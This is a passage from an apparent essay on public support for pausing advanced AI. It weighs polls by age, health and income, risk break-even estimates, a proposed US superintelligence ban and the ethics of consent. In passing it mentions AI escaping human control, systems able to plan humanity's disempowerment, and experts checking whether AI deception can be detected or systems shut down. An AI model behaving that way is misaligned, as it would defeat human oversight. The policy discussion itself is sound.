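| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban rather than mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when respondents could choose safety standards instead. The wording probably favoured the standards. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the standards option included a promise to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the ban option included no such promise. But support for a local ban on data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, once the alternative included safety rules. Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause seem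 to want somebody in control of AI, and would accept rules that achieve this without a halt.

None of these questions gave the length of the pause, the risk it would remove or the benefits it would delay, so they are weak evidence of how much risk reduction people would demand for each year of waiting. The Australian survey that described a ten-year delay and its effect on the risk is better evidence.

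### Why are older people not keener on AI?

In the 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. If people cared only about living longer, the old would oppose it most. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a 75-year-old who expects a radical success would accept a year's delay only if it removed about three percentage points of risk, while a 30-year-old in a rich country would accept it even if it removed almost no risk.

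The newer evidence is more complicated. These are the answers by age from AI Policy Institute (2026):

| Age | Would ban more powerful AI rather than have no regulation | Would ban it rather than set safety standards | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 64% | 24% | 41% |
| 35–49 | 53% | 20% | 50% |
| 50–64 | 61% | 19% | 53% |
| 65 and over | 74% | 21% | 73% |

Older voters are still the most worried about AI and the most opposed to leaving it unregulated. Similarly, in a Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over considered regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. But when the choice is between a ban and safety standards, age makes no clear difference. In the 2026 data, each age group has only 200 to 300 respondents, so gaps of less than about ten points may be chance.

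The simplest explanation is that older people do not expect AI to lengthen their lives. In the 2023 poll they were much more sceptical than younger people that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans, and also less likely to think that it could cause extinction. Suppose a 75-year-old discounts the future at 3% a year, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks that successful AI would either give her 1,400 years of life or change nothing for her. If she thinks the chance of the long life is below about one in ten, she should support a delay out of self-interest alone, even if it made the AI no safer.

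Concern for grandchildren would work in the same direction. If she expects the radical success but cares about two young grandchildren as much as about herself, the reduction she should require falls from three points a year to about one.

Familiarity may also play a part, since voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, according to a December 2025 Fox News poll. But in another Fox News poll, from April 2026, more voters under 30 said AI hurts than said it helps in every area the poll covered, including their own lives. The young are also the most pessimistic about jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen most among younger adults.

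Nobody seems to have asked people of different ages whether they would support a pause if AI could otherwise cure ageing. Until someone does, the polls cannot show whether older people would give up longer lives for safety or just doubt that AI could provide them.

### Whose interests a pause would serve

Health divides people more sharply than age. Someone with a 20% chance of dying in the next year who expects a radical success should, on selfish grounds, oppose a year's delay unless it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 18 percentage points, which few pauses could do. Such patients are a small minority, but they have a stronger personal stake than almost anyone else, and patient groups have often won faster access to experimental drugs.

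The effect of income is harder to predict. The economic models assume that successful AI makes everyone richer, which implies that poorer people should want it sooner. But many workers expect it to make them poorer. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Workers who expect to lose their income have reason to support a delay even if they don't think about extinction.

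The main conflict between countries is over who decides whether to pause. People in poor countries have somewhat more to lose from waiting, but they have no vote in the countries that lead in AI. Those countries could pause against poor people's interests and make them wait for treatments, or go ahead and expose them to a catastrophe in return for treatments that reach them decades late.

### Extinction is a weak campaign theme

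When the Seismic Foundation tested messages about AI in November 2025, extinction was the weakest theme. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a similar pattern in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled said extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

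These answers are hard to take at face value. Someone who expected AI to kill her family would presumably care more about it than about petrol prices. Some respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, and others may have agreed with an alarming statement without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up. People may also see no point in worrying about something they cannot influence.

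The subject has since become much more prominent, so the message tests may be out of date. Axios reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, which accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew more than 110 million views in September 2026. But Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, and these issues remain easier to campaign on.

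A campaign built on these other concerns could win a majority for the wrong measure. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the building of AI data centres until Congress regulates AI and its effects on energy costs and the environment (Mollenkamp, *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*). This would slow AI in the United States, but the halt could end once electricity bills were under control, even if AI were no safer.

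### The current proposals

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more direct proposal in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include systems that only match human abilities across a wide range of tasks, systems that could easily be modified to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

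The bill's pause and its ban need different justifications, because the pause only delays the technology while the ban forbids it however safe it becomes. The 50-year-old worker in the worked estimate should support the ban only if she expects the risk to stay above 18%, or expects much smaller benefits from AI than the estimate assumes. Longtermism does not clearly support a permanent ban either, since humanity might need advanced AI to survive other dangers.

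Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligent AI. Congress has not passed the bill. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that Sanders has urged candidates to talk about the issue. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, but President Trump opposes one because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

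The talks between the United States and China have not produced a pause. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

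American voters would support an international agreement on safety standards, but less strongly than they support rules at home. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, after reading that China might continue without restrictions, 55% favoured working with other countries on shared standards and 26% were opposed. In a separate question, 71% cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage than about giving developers freedom to innovate. A pause would satisfy both preferences only if China joined it.

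### Which pauses ordinary voters could support

| Pause | Who has reason to support it |
|---|---|
| A year or two before launch, when the risk is 10% or more and research is lowering it | Most adults, except some who are old or seriously ill and expect radical medical gains |
| About 11 years, while the risk falls from 20% to 6% | The average person alive today, counting only years of life |
| Another 18 years, until the risk is 0.9% | Longtermists, and people who care strongly about later generations |
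| A permanent ban | People who think the risk will always exceed their break-even risk |

An ordinary voter's support for a pause should therefore depend on continued progress in AI safety. A law could make the pause expire each year unless the government renews it, and allow renewal only if independent experts find that the past year's research has made AI substantially safer. This would also reduce the danger that a temporary pause becomes permanent, which Bostrom lists among many ways a pause could fail. Progress would be hard to measure because no one can observe the probability of extinction. Experts would have to judge it from evidence such as whether they can detect deception in AI systems or reliably shut them down, and both supporters and opponents of the pause would have reasons to dispute that evidence.

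Exempting medical AI would reduce the harm to the people who would lose most from a pause. If specialised systems could halve a 75-year-old's chance of dying during the pause, she should accept a year's delay in return for a risk reduction of about 1.5 percentage points, instead of three. The definition in the Sanders and Casar bill leaves some room for this exemption, because a system that can only design drugs does not match people across a broad range of tasks. But such a system may also help someone design a poison or a virus, and a company could describe a general system as medical to escape the rules.

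Voters may suspect that longtermists who campaign for a short pause really want one lasting decades and will find reasons to extend it. Shulman and Thornley discuss the same problem with spending, and advise longtermists to commit publicly to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, even after governments have adopted every measure that passes it. For a pause, the equivalent commitment would be to support ending it once another year no longer benefits the people alive today. A longtermist who made this commitment would be agreeing to a launch at a risk of 6% when she would prefer to wait for 0.9%. She could still try to persuade voters to care more about future generations, which would lower the risk at which they wanted to launch.

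### Would visible benefits change voters' minds?

Voters might accept more risk once they can see what AI does for them. In the 2023 poll, people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Similarly, the 50-year-old worker in the worked estimate would accept an 18% risk instead of 10% if she came to think that a radical success was as likely as a modest one.

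So far, however, opinion seems to have moved the other way as AI has spread. In the December Fox News poll, monthly use of AI was up six points over the second half of 2025, and 63% of voters were very or extremely worried about AI, up seven points in two years. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, only 34% of voters thought the benefits of AI outweighed the costs, and 57% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Opinion was much more favourable in a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, in which 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm. But in a Monmouth University poll about two months earlier, only 9% expected more good than harm, so differences between the questions could explain the whole change.

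The benefit that matters most in the models is longer life, and most people have not yet seen AI provide it. If AI produced a treatment that halved cancer deaths, opposition to a pause should grow first among the old and the ill, who now seem the least interested in what AI could do for them. But visible benefits could also weaken the case for taking the risk, because people would have less to gain from building more dangerous AI systems if existing ones were already curing diseases.

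### The argument from consent

Critics such as Häggström argue that these calculations omit consent, which they see as the main issue. An employer who secretly moved a worker's pension into an excellent investment would still wrong her. Similarly, a company that launched an AI with a 5% risk of catastrophe could not treat the worker's break-even risk of 18% as her permission.

The polls suggest that most Americans have not given companies permission to build AI smarter than humans. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Voters also want a say in how AI develops, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

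One objection to the argument from consent is that it is impossible to get everyone's consent. Governments build roads and license power stations knowing that some people will die as a result, and they rely on elections, laws and courts, not each person's agreement, to make those decisions legitimate. The argument is more plausible if it requires only a similar public decision about superintelligence. It could then justify a launch instead of a pause, if voters understood the risk and chose to take it.

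A second objection is that a pause also imposes a risk. A patient who dies during the delay has not agreed to wait, and Barnett compares a pause to stopping a surgeon at gunpoint. But the patient's claim is weaker if the operation that would save her might also kill everyone outside the hospital, because people can usually refuse to be put in danger for someone else's benefit, even a very large one. This supports waiting for a public decision, but it does not justify governments in delaying that decision indefinitely.

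There is little agreement about who should make decisions about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. But in Fox News's December 2025 poll, men and voters over 65 wanted Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor itself. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey put international bodies among their top choices.

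An international decision would fit the argument best, since an AI catastrophe would not be confined to one country. Americans are only about 4% of the people who would be at risk, and Congress could consent only on their behalf.
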